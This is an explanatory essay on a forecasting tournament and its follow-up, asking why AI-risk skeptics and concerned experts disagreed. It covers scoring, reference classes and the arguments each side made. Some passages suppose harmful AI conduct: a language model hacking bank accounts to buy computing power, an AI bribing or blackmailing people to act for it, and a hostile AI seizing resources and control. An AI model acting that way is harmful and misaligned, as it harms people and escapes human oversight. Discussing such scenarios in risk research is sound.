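# How AI risk skeptics and concerned experts disagreed in forecasting tournaments

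## Forecasting tournaments and the dispute over AI risk

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ("the tournament") on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists in those threats took part alongside "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. The specialists gave higher estimates of the risks, especially for AI, and four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. In April and May 2023 FRI assembled 22 people for a smaller study ("the follow-up") to find out why.

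FRI first wanted to put probability estimates on the record. Its research director, Ezra Karger, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in policy debates about these dangers rarely state the probability they are starting from. FRI then wanted to explain why the estimates differed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues considered four explanations: that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other, that they disagreed about what AI would do by 2030, that they disagreed about the longer run, or that they held different views of how the world works, apart from AI. At the start of the follow-up, the 11 less worried participants (the skeptics) had a median estimate of 0.1% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median among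 the 11 concerned participants was 25%.

### How superforecasters earned the name

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting hundreds of political, economic and military events. The questions had to be concrete enough to settle. One from 2011, cited in *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012.

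IARPA judged the teams by Brier score (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, 2023). The score is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the score if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always adds 0.25, so a forecaster can't win by answering 50% to everything.

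The Good Judgment Project, whose members included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won in each of the four years with volunteers from all over the world. Every year it put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, the superforecasters, in teams of their own. Mellers and colleagues later found that more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in how people turn a hunch into a number. Avoiding noise is a real skill, but a forecaster who has it can still start from the wrong precedents.

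The record also covers short periods. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions about events up to two years ahead. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days, whereas the year 2100 was 77 years away when the follow-up began.

Evidence on longer horizons is thin. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of those forecasts came due only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, and that accuracy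 fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter run. They had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They also list small samples and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses, and say it is surprising that they found anything worth reporting. Some foresight at 25 years therefore seems possible on favorable questions, but nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts made 77 years ahead about an event with no direct precedent.

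Forecasts of very small probabilities are also hard to test. If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2100, a forecaster who said 0.1% will have a Brier score only about a ten-thousandth of a point better than one who said 1%. Even a forecast of 25% would not be refuted, since it meant that survival was three times as likely as disaster. People may also be bad at expressing such small probabilities. When FRI surveyed the general public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, answering a reader below Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, guessed that the wording mattered less for tournament participants because they either had settled views already or were used to thinking in probabilities.

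*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests that participants may also have argued differently about more distant questions, looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs as the risk of an embarrassing score fell.

None of this makes the superforecasters' forecasts worthless or favors the specialists, who also have no track record at that range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

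### Reference classes and starting probabilities

A reference class is the group of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. The same event can have different base rates in different reference classes. For example, a forecaster might estimate whether a restaurant opening next month will close within two years. If four of the last five restaurants at that address closed within two years, but only one of the owner's ten previous restaurants did, the base rate is 80% for the address and 10% for the owner, even though both records are accurate.

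The forecaster has to choose between them by thinking about causes, not by arithmetic. The earlier places may have failed because of the corner (no parking, say) or because of the people who ran them.

The choice matters because forecasters, as Tetlock and colleagues describe it, begin with a prior belief, often the base rate, and update it with whatever else they know. Suppose the restaurant gets a glowing review, of a kind three times as common among restaurants that survive as among restaurants that close. Both forecasters should now think closure less likely. The one who began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, divides the odds by three and arrives at 57%. The one who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, does the same and arrives at just under 4%. They are still very far apart, even though they agreed on what the review meant and both updated correctly.

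By the same calculation, an AI risk skeptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not to move from 0.1% to 25%. A single argument or news story is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, so a person's final estimate depends a good deal on their initial one.

Good forecasters know that a single comparison can mislead. The Good Judgment Project's training told people to consider several reference classes, and trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones, though the training also covered other habits. In world politics, often no class fits well. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a precedent for the threats, but circumstances in 2023 were different from those in 1962. An analyst of the Syrian civil war can compare it with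 earlier civil wars, but these are few and unlike one another. Finding a suitable class for AI is even harder. The skeptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants relied on what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

Forecasters also have to match a base rate to the length of time in question. If the chance of an event is *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war therefore comes to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues use this example to show two common mistakes: adding the yearly figures, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%. Running the formula backwards over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the concerned median of 25% is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1 in 270 each year, and the skeptics'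 0.1% to about 1 in 77,000. (AI risk need not be constant from year to year, so these figures only help with scale.)

### The outcomes they forecast

FRI's two studies used different definitions of disaster, and people who quote the results often confuse the definitions. The table gives the median forecasts up to 2100 that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

| Outcome caused by AI | What has to happen | Study | Less worried group | More worried group |
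|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | At least 10% of the world's people die within five years | Tournament | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out | Tournament | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Follow-up, at the start | 0.1% (skeptics) | 25% (concerned) |
| Mass death | More than 60% of the world's people die within five years | Follow-up | 1% (skeptics) | 32% (concerned) |

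"Unrecoverable collapse" here means a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population below 1 million for at least a million continuous years. The definition excludes a disaster that kills 90% of people and sets civilization back ten thousand years. It also excludes a future in which AI runs the world and humans remain numerous and reasonably prosperous, however little say they have in it.

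The strictness affects the two groups differently. The skeptics' median is about ten times as high for the death of 60% of humanity (1%) as for existential catastrophe, while the concerned participants' median rises only from 25% to 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that skeptics might think mass death likelier than the end of humanity because people in remote places are hard to kill and societies may respond effectively to an extreme catastrophe. But 1% and 32% are still far apart, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

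The tournament's median forecasts for human extinction from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These figures are sometimes given as estimates of AI risk alone, including at one point in Karger's interview with Rodriguez.

### The two camps

The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" are relative. Of the 11 skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Many of them found the risk worrying. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another objected to the label because they were worried about AI, even though they thought extinction by 2100 was much less likely than some others did. A third saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

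The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who know AI well. Several had good public track records on short-run forecasting questions, the same kind of evidence that earns superforecasters their reputation. Members of both groups stressed how uncertain such long-range forecasts are, and one concerned participant called their own forecast a very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate.

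FRI chose these people because they disagreed. It looked for skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and for concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The highest opening forecast among the skeptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned was 4%, so the two groups did not overlap. The 250-fold difference between their medians therefore describes groups selected for their opposing views, not AI experts and forecasters in general. The tournament's figures are a better guide to that broader difference, though its experts were not a representative sample either.

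### Adversarial collaboration

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together, state each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the method, traces it in *Adversarial Collaboration* to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would find an explanation within minutes that saved the theory. He did the same when she tested his view. Kahneman used the term "15 IQ point benefit" for people's ability to explain away a surprise that they could not have anticipated.

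Kahneman later developed a protocol during a friendly disagreement with other researchers about regret, unaware that Latham and Locke had carried out a similar collaboration in 1988. He then took on a harder collaboration with Ralph Hertwig, who often worked with one of Kahneman's fiercest critics. Both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, so they brought in Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Under their published protocol, the arbiter keeps the records, both sides accept beforehand that the initial study will be inconclusive, and each side can propose another experiment once the results are in.

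Kahneman expected even successful adversarial collaborations to change few minds. He valued them mainly as an alternative to "angry science", the usual exchange of hostile critiques and replies. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), a later survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, is slightly more encouraging. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Their projects had all finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

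Kahneman and his adversaries could run an experiment, but nobody can run one on the year 2100. FRI instead had the participants search for cruxes, questions whose answers would be expected to change someone's estimate of the risk, and concentrate on those whose answers would be known by 2030.

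## How the tournament and its follow-up were run

FRI's researchers wrote all the questions for the tournament, and Karger told Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the definitions took about six months. Earlier writers had used phrases like "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to human extinction, so two people who gave different probabilities might not have been disagreeing. In the follow-up, participants proposed their own questions.

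The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper that draws on its forecasts. All participants had to estimate the main risks, including those from AI and nuclear war, over periods ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI experiment.

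### Who took part

In the spring of 2022, Tetlock's team advertised for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. According to *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they would be paid between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The team also wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and chose more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions were about AI.

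In the end 169 people took part, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (FRI reversed these two figures in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and other writers have copied the mistake. The breakdown in its full report settles the matter: 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.)

Karger calls this a "convenience sample" of people who were available and willing, and he doesn't claim that it represents experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect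 membership in a particular intellectual community, as well as the difference between specialists and generalists.

### From solo forecasts to mixed teams

Participants first made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might discuss pandemics with a nuclear weapons specialist. Next, FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members argued and revised again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

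Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. The stages let FRI compare what participants believed before any discussion, after hearing from their peers, and after hearing from the other side.

A weakness of this design is that the two sides met late, after many participants had tired. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups started out almost equal in size, but at those rates about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, so experts on mixed teams were increasingly likely to be outnumbered. The experts who stayed may also have differed from those who left, for example by caring more about the subject.

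### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For the short-run questions, FRI held part of its grant in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It calculated the bonuses with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they actually believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability of *r* expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*². This penalty is smallest, at 0.21, when *r* is 0.7, and rises to 0.25 if the person exaggerates and reports 0.9.

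Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about 2100. Few people will think harder today for a few dollars paid in 78 years, and a forecaster who correctly predicted human extinction could not be paid at all. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

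FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group will say. For each long-run risk, participants gave their own estimate and predicted the estimates of the superforecasters and of the relevant experts, whose answers they couldn't see. If a group is thoughtful and well informed, the best way to predict its answers is to consider the evidence its members will consider, which should lead to a careful forecast.

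Karger and his collaborators had compared two ways of rewarding forecasters in a study of 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers could be checked. They paid one group of 500 for accuracy and another 500 for matching superforecasters' answers, and gave the remaining 500 no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

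That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reciprocal scoring works for questions about 2100. The method depends on the target group being right, or at least sensible. Karger's own example is that someone asked to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex question might answer 50%. Similarly, a participant who thought the superforecasters were complacent about AI would have had a financial reason to predict a lower risk than they themselves believed. Partly for this reason, FRI also asked for people's own beliefs, with no reward attached, and it mainly reports those figures. The tournament's well-known forecasts for 2100 therefore had no accuracy payment behind them, even though FRI had designed one.

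The predictions of other people's views were still useful data. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI expected everyone else's long-range AI forecasts to be higher than they were.

FRI also rewarded persuasive explanations, but the reward was supposed to depend on whether they improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can yet check this for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

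### The final forecasts on AI

The table compares the two groups' final median forecasts for AI with their medians for some other risks. "Catastrophe" means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each threat, and those for "any cause" come from experts of all kinds.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
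|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every potential cause of extinction, including biological ones, but Rosenberg and colleagues describe the difference as much more pronounced for AI. In percentage points, the gap on extinction from AI was more than five times the gap on extinction from nuclear war. The ratios were almost the same, however, as the superforecasters also put nuclear extinction at about a seventh of the experts' figure. The percentage-point gap matters more for deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, but the similar ratios are a reason to see the extinction forecasts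 as weaker evidence that the two groups reason differently about AI in particular. The catastrophe forecasts are better evidence of this, since the experts' figure was more than five times the superforecasters' for AI but only about twice as high for all causes together.

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI was about five times their median for nuclear war and 38 times their median for engineered pathogens (0.01%).

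### Objections to the tournament

Several readers and participants thought the lack of agreement had more to do with the tournament than with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, perhaps including some "AI experts" who worked on something like robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that his team seemed to become less engaged over time, posting fewer comments and chat messages.

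I don't think these objections are equally strong.

Laird's complaint has the most support. Other participants also recalled tiring by the time the mixed teams formed, when they had been participating for months and FRI no longer required them to post, and one would have preferred calls to comment threads. McCluskey's complaint is harder to reconcile with FRI's description of its sample, which included well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial laboratories, though he may not have shared a team with any of them. Alexander's complaint is plausible for the superforecasters, few of whom had worked much on existential risk, but less so for the many experts who had.

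McCluskey also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with people who thought recent AI advances were hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten smart people could hold that view. This fits the finding that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts. If they didn't expect much disagreement, they may not have had good answers ready.

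Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, assessed FRI's working paper in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written summary, their concerns included the choice of experts, a lack of training, bias from dropouts, and confidence intervals that failed to capture the uncertainty properly. FRI's intervals describe how much a group's median might vary with a different draw of similar participants, so an interval can be narrow even when every participant is very unsure.

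The tournament's design borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see controlled feedback in between, but participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. According to the same summary, which quotes the journal version of the tournament paper, Karger and colleagues now think this may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

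### Choosing people for the follow-up

FRI designed the follow-up partly to test three of these explanations: that the two sides hadn't engaged enough, that the tournament lacked experts who could make a compelling case for AI risk, and that participants hadn't understood each other. The follow-up did not try to fix the unrepresentative sample, and its one-on-one video calls made anonymity harder to maintain.

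All 11 skeptics came from the tournament. They had given low forecasts, and FRI or other participants had noticed their good written reasoning and collaborative manner. To recruit the concerned group, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk and paid for the study. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists, including people from the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

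FRI picked people who explained themselves well and were pleasant to argue with, so the conditions for persuasion were better than in most public disputes, and a failure to agree is more informative. But the skeptics had already been through one round of argument about AI and were still skeptical enough to qualify, so they were probably harder to persuade than a superforecaster new to the subject.

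### Eight weeks of argument

The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour up to that limit. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

Some of the difference came from extra work that FRI gave the skeptics. They were to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material its staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from the AI company DeepMind, the UK government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy. The skeptics also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

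The study was a fairly serious test of Alexander's suspicion that skeptics hadn't digested the arguments for AI risk. It was a weaker test of another suspicion common among the tournament's readers, that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI describes no comparable reading list for the concerned participants.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour call with someone from the other side. Each person had to summarize the other's view, and then the two looked for possible cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and left a few unmoderated.

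Participants and staff came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned about 11 of the most promising into questions for "flash" forecasts, for a total of 33. Participants were to spend around ten minutes on each question. FRI then developed four of the best into more rigorous versions that took about an hour each.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. FRI worked out the remaining number, the risk if the crux did *not* happen, from the other answers. With *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the crux, the formula is:

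P(*U* | not *C*) = [P(*U*) − P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*)] / [1 − P(*C*)]

For example, suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20%, thinks a crux has a 10% chance of happening, and would raise the risk to 50% if it did. Then the risk if it doesn't happen must be (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 16.7%. This saved participants a question, but it means that one of the two probabilities in each conditional comparison was calculated, and participants never directly endorsed it.

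### Did they understand each other?

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' and concerned participants' lists matched well. For example, both groups named the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading argument for lower risk, and the technical difficulty of making AI safe as an argument for higher risk. But skeptics often attributed to the other side a precautionary argument that even an unlikely disaster deserves great caution if it is bad enough. The concerned participants relied on this argument much less, presumably because they didn't think the disaster was unlikely.

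Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. FRI didn't directly ask people during the project whether they felt understood, but some volunteered that they didn't feel understood.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, which seems about right. Listing an opponent's arguments is easier than seeing why the opponent finds them convincing. Karger responds to this kind of objection by asking whether critics really believe that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 did not. He sees no evidence for that, though a study of this length can't rule it out.

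### What a study of 22 people can show

Each group had 11 people, so its median is the sixth-highest forecast. A small shift in the median can therefore reflect one or two people changing their minds, and the individual forecasts are more informative than the medians. The study also deliberately excluded people with views in between, who might have been easier to persuade, so the results are weak evidence of how an undecided person would respond to the same eight weeks.

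The project had no control group of similar people who forecast at the start and the end but skipped the reading and the calls. It took place just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when governments and the public were starting to react. Several participants attributed their changes to that news and not to the project. Without a control group, FRI can't tell how much the discussions changed people's forecasts, or whether they kept the two groups from moving closer in response to the news.

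Rosenberg and colleagues described "mild convergence" between the groups in their original report, but the emphasis changed after peer review. The abstract of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), as reproduced on Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, states that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates. It also calls for studies with other samples of experts. Its contrast between "AI experts" and "expert forecasters" is a little too simple, because two of the skeptics were domain experts and several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

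Open Philanthropy funded the follow-up but not the tournament. Its staff also recommended some of the concerned participants and much of the skeptics' reading, and one of the question sessions was with someone from the organization. This probably affected which arguments for concern the skeptics heard, and researchers who saw the danger differently might have made different ones. But it doesn't explain the lack of agreement well, because a funder worried about AI would, if anything, have tilted the study toward persuading the skeptics, and they hardly changed their minds.

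## Precedents the skeptics relied on

Participants in both studies had to explain their forecasts in writing, which left a good record of the past cases the skeptics had in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues quote forum posts, calls and survey answers from the follow-up under aliases, which begin with A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, quotes the tournament teams' summaries of their members' arguments about AI.

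### Predictions of disaster that failed

The most explicit list of precedents came from a skeptic called Blake, who put a 1.5% chance on AI killing at least 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and between 0.1% and 0.2% on existential catastrophe. An FRI moderator had argued on the forum that an advanced AI would seek more resources whatever its goals, and might kill everyone while acquiring them. Blake replied that, although nobody could check such arguments by observation or mathematics, it was possible to see how earlier theories of catastrophe had turned out.

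Blake named four precedents. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book, predicted mass famine. In 1910, some people feared that gas from the tail of Halley's Comet would poison them. Y2K was the worry that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The fourth was nuclear war, though Blake admitted that "the jury's still out" on it. Blake thought the warnings had been useful but had failed because the world is too complex for even a reasonable-sounding theory to capture.

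Blake offered the list as a reason to distrust theories, not as a base rate, and it is far too short to serve as one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a rate from a short record, puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures in a row. Four failures give 1 in 6, or about 17%, and getting down to 0.1% would take 998 failures. The rule starts by treating every rate as equally likely, which probably makes these estimates too high for predictions of doom. Even so, most of Blake's confidence must have come from something other than the list.

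The list also has problems as a reference class. Y2K passed quietly after programmers had spent years finding and fixing date errors. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary, but a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record would have failed whether the danger had been 0.1% or 25%. This problem is limited to extinction, because famines and computer failures leave witnesses. Failed predictions of those do count against the people who made them.

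Blake also picked only warnings that proved wrong. A fairer reference class would include some that came true, such as epidemiologists' warnings before 2020 that a pandemic was coming.

Two FRI moderators replied to Blake, and neither raised any of these objections. One asked whether Blake would worry more if a language model hacked into bank accounts to buy itself computing power. Blake said definite proof of physical harm from this kind of behavior would raise the forecast only slightly.

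The best reply came from Wesley, a concerned participant, who challenged Blake's explanation for the failures. In a recorded call, Wesley accepted that the future might go in ways nobody had predicted, but asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He argued that if people can't foresee what will happen, they have no reason to assume that humans end up fine in 99% of the cases they haven't thought of. He pointed out that humans would not exist in most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms.

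Blake responded mainly by questioning the timing. Blake compared predicting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a car would crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1, rather than just that it would crash, and found it suspicious that the window was about as long as a human life. Wesley didn't insist on the 2100 deadline, and asked whether Blake would still rely on humanity's long survival if a far more intelligent alien species arrived and wanted a different atmosphere. Blake agreed that this was the right kind of question but never gave a clear answer.

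I think Wesley made the stronger argument in this exchange, although the random atoms are a poor starting point. Humans have survived many unforeseen events, which is some evidence that such events are usually survivable. But none of them involved anything more intelligent than humans, so this record provides the least evidence about the case in dispute.

Tournament teams used a narrower class of precedents, predictions about AI itself. One team mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would arrive soon. Another thought AI experts had a record of "extreme optimism" and that forecasters should discount what they said. These precedents were meant to support later dates for AGI, which would leave less time for a catastrophe before 2100.

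Other participants replied that forecasters used to overestimate AI progress but now underestimated it. One team wrote that AI progress in particular domains was often ahead of expert predictions. Another cited a 2022 forecasting competition on the platform Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most related to safety. McCluskey, quoted in a comment on Hadshar's post, understood why someone who followed AI through headlines would see 75 years of hype. But he thought the field had recently gone from overstating its progress to understating it, and admitted that such a quick switch was unusual.

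### Slow adoption

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. FRI read the skeptics' written explanations and called three skeptics to find out how they reconciled these forecasts.

The skeptics cited self-driving cars as one precedent. A car that can handle ordinary traffic must also handle a "long tail" of situations that are individually rare but keep turning up. The skeptics expected something similar from AI in general. Even a system that had mastered 95% of mental tasks might leave many important ones that needed people.

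The skeptics also expected robotics to lag behind other AI abilities. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning has often been easier to automate than the perception and movement that small children find easy. An AI that was very good at planning might therefore have little direct power over the physical world for a long time. Ash, a skeptic, doubted that AI could cause extinction without great advances in robotics, citing their own knowledge of how hard it is to keep machines running.

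Other skeptics appealed to the history of technology more generally. Blake observed, without giving examples, that people often predict an old technology will die out when it in fact persists, because they underestimate how useful it is, how attached its users are, and how long a new generation takes to replace those users. Ash proposed a rough test that any substantially new product widely available in 2030 should already have a consumer market by 2023. Virtual reality might pass this test, but robots that could do human-level tasks would not.

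Ash also applied the delay twice, first to people deploying an AI and then to people or the AI deploying whatever the AI invents, including any weapon.

A technology may also never spread. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, whether because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The median concerned expert gave a 4% chance.

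Some concerned participants found parts of this persuasive. Quentin said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was that integrating AI into the economy would take time. But Quentin didn't think a dangerous AI would have to wait for robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of what it needed through computer systems.

Xander, another concerned participant, expected AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies because a company can add digital workers by building data centers, without waiting 20 years for a new generation of people. Dean, a skeptic, replied that data centers take years to build and that chipmakers probably couldn't increase production even fivefold. He argued that better chip-making machines designed by AI would not help immediately, because somebody would still have to build them and the factories to house them. Dean was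 discussing the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and he conceded that an AI already far beyond human level might invent ways around these limits.

Vincent, also in the concerned group, agreed that introducing new systems takes a long time, but argued that slow adoption may keep economic growth gradual even as AI approaches very dangerous capabilities. People waiting for dramatic economic changes before worrying would then get little warning.

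Vincent's point seems to me the most important qualification to the whole class. Adoption lag is the time a technology takes to reach most of its potential users, but the danger may depend on the most capable system, wherever it is. Slow adoption in hospitals that still use fax machines, for example, doesn't slow down an AI laboratory. The self-driving car is a good precedent for disasters that require AI to be running factories, farms and armies, but a poor one for a disaster that a single system could cause from a data center.

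In a call with the concerned participant Zoe, an FRI moderator attributed part of the slow progress of self-driving cars to regulators rather than to the long tail of rare driving situations. If that is right, the precedent partly reflects regulators' caution, and it applies to AI only if governments are equally cautious about software that, unlike self-driving cars, doesn't need a license.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

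Participants in both studies made this argument more often and in more detail than any other skeptical argument. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. With a population of 8 billion, that would require killing all but about one person in 1.6 million. A virus that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million survivors, 1,600 times the threshold.

Several teams identified groups of people who might survive a catastrophe. One pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand members of uncontacted tribes, who don't depend on the wider civilization. A second team noted that a single completely isolated tribe could outlast the most extreme bioweapon. In the follow-up, Ike calculated that about 75% of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than 7 million people would remain even if no one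 else survived. Claire suggested Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 that people can reach only by air or sea. Its supplies must also arrive by air or sea, which weakens the example.

Teams also expected resistance to a hostile AI. One thought that any or all of the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan might try to stop it while it was still trying to take control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories.

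The follow-up used a broader definition of disaster, so the likelihood that some people would survive is a less decisive argument against it. Wesley told Blake that hunter-gatherers in Papua New Guinea might survive in large numbers and the outcome could still count as an existential catastrophe, because their economy would be so small. Blake replied that it would count only if they remained in that condition for a million years. Under the follow-up's rules, a skeptic therefore has to expect both that some people would survive and that their descendants would recover. Recovery might be difficult if the AI that caused the collapse was still in charge.

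#### Cockroaches, ants and raccoons

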